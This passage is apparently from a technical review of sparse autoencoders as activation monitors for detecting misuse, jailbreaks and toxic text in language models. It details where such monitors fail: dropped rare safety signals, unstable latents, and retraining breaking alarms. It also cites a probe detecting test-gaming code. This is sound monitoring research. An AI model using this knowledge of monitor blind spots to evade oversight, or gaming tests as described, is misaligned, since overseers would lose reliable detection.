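The certificate counts as informative if it is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for this model. The original model's measured loss was 5.29 bits. The table covers six of the eight layers tested, and its certificates omit the sampling margin.

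| Layer | Same most likely next token as the original model | Loss with the reconstruction (bits) | Certificate with unlimited test data (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 15.72 | 26.29 |
| 16 | 18.1% | 10.72 | 17.05 |
| 20 | 36.2% | 8.73 | 12.52 |
| 24 | 46.6% | 7.90 | 10.72 |
| 28 | 49.6% | 7.84 | 10.55 |
| 30 | 67.0% | 6.21 | 7.17 |

At layer 16 and the three earlier layers tested, no amount of test data would make the certificate informative. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal attribute this to worse reconstructions in the early layers and to later layers amplifying the errors. The dictionaries are probably also part of the reason. At layer 16, the reconstruction raised the loss by 5.4 bits, about 40 times the increase that Delisle and Tan measured at the middle layer of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. The two tests used different dictionaries and text, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal applied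 a Top-k rule even to SAEs that might have been trained with another rule. Results for GPT-2 Small differed little between layers.

An informative certificate is a weak requirement for a monitor. Layer 20 meets it, although the altered model's most likely next token differs from the original's almost two thirds of the time. The certificate also covers only average behaviour. If an SAE dropped the harm direction from the earlier example and this changed the loss by the maximum of 17 bits on every harmful token, the average would change by only 0.0017 bits, far less than the sampling margin of 0.749 bits.

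### Testing one signal in four places

To test whether an SAE keeps a particular signal, a developer can train the same kind of linear probe on the activation h, the latents z, the reconstruction ĥ and the error vector h − ĥ. The conditions for a fair comparison are the same as before, and the developer should interpret the four scores on held-out data together.

| Activation | Latents | Reconstruction | Error vector | Likely meaning |
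|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Low | The code kept the signal |
| High | Low | Low | High | The code dropped the signal |
| High | High | High | High | The signal is present in both parts |
| High | Low | High | Either | The code kept the signal, but the latent probe failed to learn it |
| Low | High | Low | Either | The encoder made the signal easier to read |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | The layer lacks the signal, the labels are poor, or the signal is nonlinear |

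If the code has lost a concept, the score on the reconstruction and the latents is low. A high score on the error vector doesn't prove a loss, because a model may represent the same concept in several directions.

When a linear probe scores well on the reconstruction but not on the latents, the problem is in how the latent probe was fitted, since a linear probe on the latents can match any linear probe on the reconstruction. The latent probe may have too few labelled examples for its thousands of weights, or the developer may have restricted it to too few latents.

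If the latents outperform the activation, the small neural network from the earlier list of baselines can show whether the gain came from nonlinearity alone.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made part of this comparison while training probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. A probe on the activations had an AUROC above 0.999 even on a test set with new data sources and new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The table shows how much worse a probe on the reconstruction did.

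| SAE | Same kind of data as in training | New data and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction seemed to lose almost nothing on familiar data, so the test needs data that differ from the training set. Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAEs discard relevant information. The reconstruction may instead still contain the signal, but the probe learned a direction that works only on the familiar data. Training a reconstruction probe on some of the new data would help distinguish these explanations. If the gap closes, the information was still there.

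A quicker version keeps one trained probe and applies its weights to both parts of the activation, so the two scores add up to the original score. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a probe on Qwen3 8B that detects code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. The probe's margin divided as follows:

3.84 (activation) = 1.00 (reconstruction) + 2.84 (error vector)

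The reconstruction kept only 26% of the margin. Removing the 50 latents that best reproduced the probe's score changed 32.7% of its predictions on the reconstruction, but only 2.1% on the full activation. Studying this probe through the SAE would therefore have explained only a small part of what the probe detects.

This version shows where an existing probe gets its score, but not whether a new probe could do well on the reconstruction. A margin of 1.00 may still separate the classes if the scores within each class are also less spread out. Retraining the probe on the reconstruction would show how well a new probe can separate them.

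### Whether a few latents are enough for a decision

Many systems pass only a few selected latents to the rule that chooses an action, which can lose information even if the full code is good. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) measures this loss for a controller that chooses whether a model asks for clarification, refuses or assists. The controller receives the policy that applies to the request and whether each selected latent is on or off.

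In one example, two requests fall under the same policy, and neither activates either of the two selected latents. The table gives the loss for each choice, based on human ratings of the responses.

| Request | Ask | Refuse | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment, accessible meeting and referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricated supporting documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

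A controller that could tell the requests apart would assist with one and refuse the other, for an average loss of 0.05. If it receives the same input for both, it has to treat them alike, and the best it can do is refuse both, for a loss of 0.3125. Training cannot remove this difference of 0.2625.

Li and Shen call this difference the information gap. They separate it from two other gaps, one from allowing only simple rules and one from fitting a rule imperfectly. With 16 latents from one layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and without the policy as input, the three gaps were 0.060, 0.047 and 0.022, respectively. Better training could remove only the gap from imperfect fitting, and a more flexible rule could remove only the gap from simple rules.

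For SmolLM2, a small open model, they trained two SAEs and selected two latents from each. On 96 cases from policy areas not used to select the latents, the information gaps were 0.117 and 0.108, on a loss scale from 0 to 1. On another 80 cases, some from areas used for selection, the gaps were only about 0.035. As in the probe test, familiar data made the loss of information look smaller.

These gaps apply to a few on/off values, not to the full SAE code. Many disappeared when the controller received more latents, up to 64, but this is weak evidence that the larger sets would be enough in practice. With that many on/off values, most test cases can have their own code, and the calculation assigns each code its best choice. A fairer test would fit the rule on one set of cases and measure its loss on another. If the information gap is still large, the controller needs a different input, such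 as the latents' actual values or the activation itself.

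## Checking that training found something real and repeatable

A trained dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still be a poor basis for a monitor. Its atoms may pick out concepts no better than random directions would, or a second training run may produce different atoms. To check whether training helped, developers can train another SAE with some of its parts fixed at random values and compare the two on the same tasks. To check repeatability, they can retrain the original SAE from a different random starting point and count how many atoms reappear.

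### Looking for known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial activations because nobody knows the true features of a real language model. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them, with random positive weights. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

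They measured recovery by cosine similarity, the inner product of two unit vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. When all features were equally common, a Top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any atom of BatchTopK, which applies the Top-k rule to a whole batch of activations at once.

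In a more realistic version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. As mentioned earlier, three designs recovered only 7–9% of the features in this test at 71% explained variance. Top-k recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, which is a bad sign for monitoring because misuse is usually rare.

The results depend heavily on how researchers construct the data. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used 768 dimensions and about 60 active features. With 3,072 equally common features, a Top-k SAE's atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true directions. With about 9,200 features, the average was 0.23. We don't know which setting is closest to a language model, so we can't use these tests to estimate how many atoms of a real SAE are wrong.

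### Replacing trained parts with random ones

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, along with three restricted variants.

The frozen-decoder variant has random atoms that never change, so training can only change when the encoder uses each one. In the frozen-encoder variant, each latent takes the inner product of the activation with a fixed random direction, and training adjusts only the latent's threshold and atom. The soft-frozen variant trains everything, but each atom must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

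The headline comparison uses the best variant for each measure, and the gaps look small. For interpretability, the variants scored 0.87 and the trained SAE scored 0.90. This score is how accurately a language model, given a written description of a latent, predicts which texts activate it. Sparse probing classifies texts using only the latent that best separates a concept. The variants scored 0.69 on it, and the trained SAE scored 0.72. Causal editing tests whether swapping latents can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. The variants scored 0.73 on this test, and the trained SAE scored 0.72.

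No single variant did well on every measure, however. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents per token.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy, one latent | Probing accuracy, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
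| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests on 30 comparisons across two models and several layers. The fully trained SAE scored significantly higher on explained variance in all 30, on one-latent probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. With five latents, the trained SAE misclassified 15.1% of cases and the best variant 20.3%, so a gap of 5.2 percentage points in accuracy meant about a third more errors.

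The soft-frozen atoms are less random than their name suggests. An atom of length one can take the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is its random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to r. Its cosine similarity with u is 0.6, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore turn each atom a long way towards a useful direction. Even a stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of 0.31 with u. Under that limit, probing accuracy fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681.

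For a monitor, the frozen encoder is the most informative of the three, because it computes the latents that an SAE probe uses. The frozen-decoder variant still has a trained encoder, so its good probing score doesn't show that random directions are enough for detection. When the encoder's directions were random, accuracy fell by 8 percentage points with one latent and 12 with five, so training evidently helped individual latents pick out concepts.

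The variant still came closer than one might expect. Korznikov and colleagues explain that some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance, much as untrained patches were good enough for image classification. A monitor that combines hundreds of latents might lose even less by using a random encoder, but this experiment didn't test that.

Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the usual measures, not of SAEs. They recommend training all three variants with the same data and settings as any new SAE, repeating the comparison with several seeds, and looking at the gap on each measure separately. A developer of a monitor should also measure how well each SAE's latents detect the misuse in question on held-out data, since that measure matters most.

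### Training the same SAE twice

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so latent 512 in one run need not correspond to latent 512 in another. To compare runs, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents one to one to maximize total cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the atoms. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

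The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. Two runs of a Top-k SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. Two runs of a Top-k SAE with about 33,000 latents on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in no other run.

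Some of these unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other run had a similarity of about 0.1. A single run can therefore miss a concept that another run finds. Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced the overlap between runs, while longer training increased it.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 Top-k SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. That is much more than Paulo and Belrose found, probably because the dictionaries were smaller and the comparison used only the atoms, not the encoder directions. Stability also varied with the design. In the table, a latent is stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable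 if it reappeared in at most 5%.

| Design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| Top-k | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

At the same explained variance of 0.902, JumpReLU had about a third as many unstable latents as Top-k. More data didn't eliminate unstable latents in the main Top-k setting, where their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion training tokens.

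Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Most of the stable latents disappeared, but automatic interpretability scores could still be high. Repeating the training therefore revealed a failure that high interpretability scores could have hidden.

### Why the runs differ

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local minima of the SAE's training loss. K-SVD has local minima too, but they did little harm in denoising, because two dictionaries with equal error restore a photograph equally well and nobody has to interpret their individual atoms. Local minima matter more in compression, because a file encoded with one dictionary can't be read with another. A monitor that relies on particular latents also depends on the exact dictionary they came from.

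In theory, sparse codes can determine a dictionary uniquely. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), which argues that researchers should prioritize consistent features, adapts a uniqueness theorem to Top-k SAEs. The theorem applies when two dictionaries both reconstruct the data exactly with k atoms per vector, and neither can produce the same vector from two different codes of that size. With enough suitable training vectors, the two dictionaries must then be identical apart from the order and scale of their atoms.

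The number of vectors that guarantees this is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k atoms. For 16 atoms and k = 3, that is 3 × 560² = 940,800. For 16,384 atoms and k = 64, the number has more than 350 digits. Far fewer vectors can be enough in practice. Song and colleagues came close to full recovery with 50,000 in their small synthetic test. But the guarantee doesn't apply to real SAEs, because they leave a reconstruction error.

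Two runs can also describe the same part of the activation space with different atoms. Suppose one run learns the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another learns (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The best one-to-one pairing gives a cosine similarity of 0.6 for both, so neither atom counts as shared, although both runs' atoms span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, where the unstable atoms of one run lay in much the same lower-dimensional subspace as those of another, but few matched individually.

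The unstable latents also mattered less for reconstruction. Removing them did less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones. They were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable latents, and their descriptions mentioned substrings (fragments of words) 39% of the time, against 11%. Their small effect on reconstruction is only partly reassuring for monitoring, because a rare safety signal also contributes little to average reconstruction.

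### Designs that repeat better

A more stable SAE is an improvement only if it also reconstructs well or detects more, because repeatability alone is easy to achieve. A cosine transform is the same every time, and so is a random dictionary with a saved seed.

Archetypal SAEs gain stability by tying their atoms to the data. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) summarises a vision model's activations with 32,000 cluster centres and makes each atom a weighted average of these centres, with positive weights that add up to one. A relaxed version adds a small learned correction. The table shows results for the vision model DINOv2, where stability is the average cosine similarity between paired atoms from different runs.

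| Method | Explained variance | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |
| Convex matrix factorisation, an older method | 55.5% | 0.93 |

The relaxed version kept nearly all of the Top-k SAE's accuracy and was as stable as the older method. Part of this stability may come from starting the atoms at the cluster centres instead of at random directions, as the published pseudocode does, because runs that share centres then start with the same dictionary. But the relaxed version also did better than the Top-k SAE on a separate test, in which Fel and colleagues made collages of known objects and checked whether single latents could identify each object. On DINOv2, accuracy was 0.94 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.81 for the Top-k SAE. Whether the method works as well on language models remains to be tested.

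Choi and colleagues instead return to the alternating scheme of K-SVD, replacing the encoder with a separate search for each activation's code. On two vision and two language models, the atoms were 17.6% more consistent across runs than the average of six SAE designs, and the codes were 35.9% more consistent. However, the method brings back the slow search that SAE encoders were meant to avoid.

In their synthetic tests, agreement between runs had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true atoms across methods and settings. Low agreement is therefore a useful warning when the true features are unknown, but high agreement is weaker evidence of recovery if the design forces the runs to agree.

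Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary from ordinary SAEs. They pooled the atoms of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the atoms most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the result. Its explained variance stayed close to that of a normal SAE. This method requires several training runs, but the operator then runs only one encoder.

### Latents that match but never activate

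An SAE has an encoder as well as atoms, and an alarm depends on the encoder. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether latents whose atoms match a known feature actually activate when that feature is present. Bal used a small artificial network that compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained a good Top-k SAE and a deliberately poor one on the network's activations, and counted a feature as recovered if at least one atom had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.90 or more with it.

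In the good SAE, all 22 features passed the 0.90 limit, but the latents for two of them (9%) never activated in 500 samples that contained the feature. In the poor SAE, 18 features passed, and the latents for three of them (17%) never activated. Bal's headline figure of 77% comes from an earlier run of the poor SAE and covers the best matches for all 22 features, though only about a tenth of the features passed in that run. It is therefore not the failure rate among features that appeared to be recovered.

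The silent latents in the good SAE had matches with similarities above 0.999. Each case involved two features pointing in opposite directions, like hostility at −2 and flattery at 2 in the earlier example. An SAE with only the latent ReLU(x − 1) activates for flattery and never for hostility, but its atom matches both features perfectly if the comparison ignores the sign. Keeping the sign would reveal the mismatch with hostility without running the encoder.

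Bal also tested what each latent does by setting it to zero and comparing the change in its own feature's output with the average change in the other features' outputs. The median ratio was 134 for the good SAE and 68 for the poor one. This test matters for claims about how the model works and for attempts to change its behaviour. An alarm needs only the simpler check that the latent activates on positive cases and stays off on harmless ones.

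In a check of a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, only seven of 83 concepts had a matching atom, even with the threshold for a match lowered to 0.5. One of the seven latents never activated, but seven cases are too few to estimate a rate. One atom was also the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so a label based only on the closest match would have been unreliable.

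### What retraining costs a monitor

Suppose an operator sets an alarm to go off when latent 512 exceeds 4.5, because the texts that activate it most strongly concern explosives. After retraining, latent 512 will probably respond to something unrelated. The operator can look for the old latent's closest match, but the old threshold may not suit it. If the match has a cosine similarity of 0.7, an activation of length 5 along the old direction has an inner product of 3.5 with the new one, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

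Researchers also can't safely reuse explanations written for one SAE's latents when they train another. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. In one pair of matched latents, the first responded to medical topics and the second to mathematical expressions and code. Song and colleagues point out that researchers have to interpret inconsistent latents again after every training run.

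A classifier trained on the latents is easier to replace. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, Ghosh and colleagues found that only 29% of latents closely matched the reference after 50 million tokens, yet probing with one latent was about as accurate as with the reference. This test picks the best latent again for each SAE, much as refitting a probe would, so an operator who has kept the labelled examples can refit the probe and may well get the same score. The new probe can still make different mistakes, so the operator should compare the two on individual cases as well as on average.

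Refitting requires labels, though, and an alarm based on a concept that only the SAE revealed has no labelled examples, so it is the most likely to be lost in retraining. The operator can reduce this risk by saving texts that activate the latent, and similar texts that don't, as soon as the latent is found. A direct L2 probe avoids this problem because retraining it to convergence on the same activations and labels gives the same detector.

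Bal advises operators to repeat the validation whenever they retrain an SAE, and to tie each SAE version to the exact model version and kind of data they validated it on. Repeating the validation matters because retraining can change the result. When Bal retrained the poor SAE with the same configuration but stricter control of the computation, the share of features that passed the 0.90 limit rose from about 11% to 82%.

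Operators should save the trained weights themselves, along with the thresholds, explanations and probes that depend on them, because the training code and seed are not enough to reproduce the same version. The same release of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, rounds differently on Windows and Linux, and in Bal's test this changed the number of recovered features from 19 to 18. Bal recommends using even a validated latent's activation only to send a case for closer review, and never to trigger an automatic action by itself.

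## Detecting misuse: dictionary features against direct probes

When developers know what they want to detect and have labelled examples of it, they can train a direct probe on the activations and another probe on an SAE's latents, then compare the two on new data. Researchers have done this for harmful requests, jailbreaks, toxic text and leaked personal data. Direct probes performed better in most of the careful comparisons. Some of the exceptions disappear when both probes can use the same tokens, but at least one does not.

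### Harmful requests with unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected SAE probes to work better than direct probes on unfamiliar data. A direct probe can use any pattern that separates the training examples, including accidental ones. A probe limited to a few latents can use fewer patterns, and if those latents represent concepts such as danger or violence, it should still work when the wording changes.

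The experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training prompts. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks to harmful prompts and turned harmful-looking text into harmless tasks, for example by asking the model only to count the words in it. A separate test set of 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training set.

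The direct probe was almost perfect even on the new prompts. The best single latent couldn't fit the training set. An SAE probe with about 20 latents classified familiar prompts almost perfectly but did distinctly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted.

Since the direct probe left almost no room for improvement, this test could show that SAE probes were worse but not that they were better. It is good evidence that detecting this kind of harmful request doesn't require an SAE, but weaker evidence about harder tasks. The test also used a fixed list of new jailbreaks. A user who keeps rewording a request until the monitor misses it would be harder for either kind of probe to catch.

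The SAE did help the researchers clean the data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They also found differences in formatting, such as closing brackets, and removed them before the final comparison. Without this cleaning, the direct probe would presumably have relied on these differences and done worse on new data.

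However, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, found that SAE features are susceptible to such shortcuts too.

### Scarce, unbalanced and wrong labels

A single task could be an unlucky choice for SAEs, so in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested them on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from spam and hate speech to the occupations of public figures. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe the results as "substantially more negative" than those in their earlier post on SAE probes.

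Their main test simulates a developer who trains five ordinary kinds of classifier on the activations, picks the one with the best AUROC on validation data, and measures it on test data. The developer then repeats the process with SAE probes among the options. If SAE probes are useful, the average test score should rise. This avoids training many SAE probes and reporting whichever does best on the test set.

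The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes. In the tests with wrong labels and shifted data, the validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the activations.

| Condition | Range tested | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
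| Plentiful, balanced data | up to 1,024 training examples | slightly lower average score |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive | no meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | 0 to 50% of labels flipped | no meaningful gain |
| Shifted data | 8 tasks, some in another language | often worse |

Tests on Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results for the first four conditions. The result for scarce data is the most surprising, because a sparse basis should help most there. But it should help only if the concept lies along a few latents. On almost all the tasks, the SAE probes improved steadily with more latents, so most of these concepts were evidently spread over many.

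A latent that detects a concept well in one dataset can fail in another. In one task, a single latent identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent didn't activate on the French phrase at all. Its automatically generated description mentioned living rooms and parlours, so an operator who trusted the description would have expected the latent to work in both languages.

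Latents did show some promise where labels contained systematic mistakes. CoLA, a widely used dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, has many doubtful labels. When three language models voted on 1,000 of its sentences, the majority disagreed with the label on 25%. On sentences with wrong labels, a single latent that responded to ungrammatical text was right more often than an SAE probe with 128 latents, which did considerably better than a direct probe. Across all sentences, the three were about equally accurate. The researchers could also find many of the doubtful labels with the direct probe, by looking at the sentences where it disagreed most confidently with the label.

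### Using every token

The probes in these tests mostly used one token, usually the last. This works if the model has gathered the relevant information there. Smith and colleagues found only a small benefit from using all the tokens, and suggest that Gemma collects information about harm in the token that marks the end of the user's message. In other tasks, the evidence may remain spread across the text.

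Max pooling, which takes the largest value of each latent over all tokens, is a simple way to search a whole text. It works much worse on raw coordinates. Suppose a token is harmful when its first coordinate is larger than its second. A direct probe then has weights (1, −1), and an SAE has a latent ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

| Text | Activations of its two tokens | Largest value of each coordinate | Largest value of the latent |
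|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (3, 0) and (0, 3) | (3, 3) | 3 |
| Harmless | (3, 3) and (0, 0) | (3, 3) | 0 |

After max pooling, the two texts have identical raw coordinates, but the latent still separates them. A direct probe can also separate them if it scores each token and then takes the largest score, instead of pooling the coordinates first. The largest score is 3 for the harmful text and 0 for the harmless one.

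An attention probe goes further and learns how much weight to give each token:

score = Σ aₜ(v·hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σ exp(q·hₛ)

Here hₜ is the activation of token t, and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens s. The direction q determines each token's weight in the score, and v determines the value that this weight multiplies. Training fits both directions to labelled texts, without an SAE.

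Kantamneni and colleagues tested pooling on 60 of their tasks. The table shows how often an SAE probe was the best method.

| SAE probe uses | Direct probe uses | Tasks on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max pooling | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max pooling | Last token or attention | 8.7% |

On one hate-speech dataset, the direct probe on the last token had an AUROC of 0.722, the better of two SAE probes with max pooling had 0.788, and the attention probe had 0.812. Without the attention probe for comparison, the SAE would have seemed to provide a substantial improvement.

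Weak pooling may also explain why SAE probes were slightly better than direct probes at detecting biology-related misuse in a 2024 Anthropic study. The direct probes used the largest value of each raw coordinate, which Kantamneni and colleagues found to work poorly. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) lists both attention and SAEs among the ways researchers are trying to improve on simple linear probes.

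### Moderation with GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* is more favourable to SAEs. Henk Tillman and Dan Mossing trained an SAE with 512,000 latents on GPT-4o and used it to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. The SAE probes used max pooling and the 1,000 latents whose averages differed most between the classes. In their summary, Tillman and Mossing report that SAE probes beat direct probes on most of the tasks.

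However, the direct probes used only the last token, and there was no attention probe. When Tillman and Mossing applied max pooling to the raw activations, performance went down, as the example above would suggest. The advantage therefore resembles the 19.6% in the table, which comes from the comparison without the attention probe. Sentiment was an exception. There, max pooling did worse than the last token when there were few labels, probably because the model had already summarised the review by its end.

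A prompted probe is another way to gather the evidence in one place. It adds a question after the text, such as whether the text contains violence, and uses the activation at the point where the model is about to answer. This method needed the fewest labelled examples of those tested, and with plenty of examples it did about as well as the SAE probe. It doesn't need an SAE, but it requires extra computation for every text it checks.

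The prompted probe was also more reliable on unfamiliar data. Tillman and Mossing tested probes for harassment and violence on two kinds of shift, one from English training data to other languages and one between conversations and other text. In two of the four tests, SAE probes did worse on the new data than direct probes with the same score on familiar data. Prompted probes matched or beat the direct probes in all four.

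The moderation tests were fairly small. The harassment test had 149 positive and 373 negative passages, so an AUROC of 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.02, and differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be due to chance. Tillman and Mossing also report that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly beat their best methods, although its training dataset was different and larger.

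### Toxic text and transfer between models

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a more consistent advantage for SAEs on jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. They used released SAEs for three Gemma 2 models. They summed each latent's values over all the tokens and set the result to 1 if the sum exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, so the classifier received a list of the concepts that appeared somewhere in the text.

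They measured performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of positive cases that the detector catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On toxic text, classifiers trained on these lists scored about 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.80–0.85 for classifiers trained on the raw activations. The difference remained with less training data. But Kantamneni and colleagues criticised this study for giving the SAE probe every token and the direct probe only the last one. They also found that replacing pooled latents with zeros and ones made their own SAE probes worse.

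Transfer between languages was less successful. Classifiers trained on English toxic text scored 15–20% lower on other languages than classifiers trained on those languages. The full list of latents gave the best individual results but varied widely. Small selections of latents scored higher on average and varied less, so they may be safer for a monitor that has to work in many languages.

Gallifant and colleagues also tested whether one model's latents could predict another model's mistakes. They gave questions to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and labelled its answers as correct or incorrect. Classifiers using the 2B model's latents predicted these labels nearly as well as classifiers using the 9B model's own latents, and sometimes better. F1 was above 0.8 with the correct background text, but fell by about 20% when the researchers removed or swapped that text.

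This could let developers monitor a large model by running a small one. But the smaller model sees only the question and background text, so its latents can indicate only what is predictable from that text, such as the question's difficulty, and not what happened inside the larger model on a particular run. That may be enough for detecting misuse, since the evidence is often in the user's request.

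### A benchmark with a much larger gap

*Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) reports far larger losses from SAEs than the other studies do. Its benchmark, SAEGuardBench, compares eight jailbreak detection methods on six datasets and four models.

| Model | AUROC with raw activations | AUROC with SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
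| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

The gap remained with other layers, wider SAEs and nonlinear classifiers. Rahman attributes it to training SAEs for reconstruction, which favours directions with high variance over those that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Among the safety-related directions, the second principal component accounted for 13% of the variance in the reconstructions but 58% in the reconstruction errors. One would expect this if SAEs drop rare safety signals.

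Lost information can't fully explain the score of 0.477 for Llama 3.1 8B, though, since guessing would score about 0.5. A lower score suggests that the probe learned a pattern that was reversed in the test data, or that the SAE didn't suit the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues used a different SAE for the same model and found a few tasks on which SAE probes clearly beat direct ones. The table is good evidence that an SAE can badly harm detection, but it doesn't reliably show how much harm a typical SAE would do.

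Rahman also combined the latents with the raw activations in one classifier, which recovered 88–106% of the direct probe's performance. Since the combined input includes everything the direct probe uses, a well-fitted classifier should recover about 100%. Where it recovered less, the extra latents had made the classifier harder to fit. At best, adding them improved on the direct probe's performance by 6%.

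Rahman therefore recommends using a direct probe to decide whether to flag a prompt, and an SAE to list the most active latents on flagged prompts to help a person interpret the flag. The direct probe had an AUROC of 0.957 on jailbreak datasets it wasn't trained on. For 98% of harmful prompts, at least one of the ten most active latents had a label related to safety. To judge how useful these explanations are, an operator would also need the same figure for harmless prompts that the probe flagged by mistake.

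Artificial data offer a cleaner test of whether noisy labels cause the gap. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses activations built from known features, so every label is correct. Direct probes still detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE, so noisy labels can't explain the gap here. However, the probes were trained on two million labelled activations, far more than a developer is likely to have for misuse.

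### Personal data at Rakuten

The strongest evidence for SAE probes comes from a system in commercial use. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to filter personal data out of messages to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the detector the two companies built. Llama 3.1 8B processes each message alongside the main model, and a classifier on Llama's activations labels each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

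The companies couldn't train on customers' personal data, so they trained the detector on synthetic messages in English and Japanese and tested it on real ones. They focused on recall because missing personal data was worse than removing too much. The SAE probe had higher recall than the direct probes and the attention probes, and its advantage over the direct probes was especially large on real messages.

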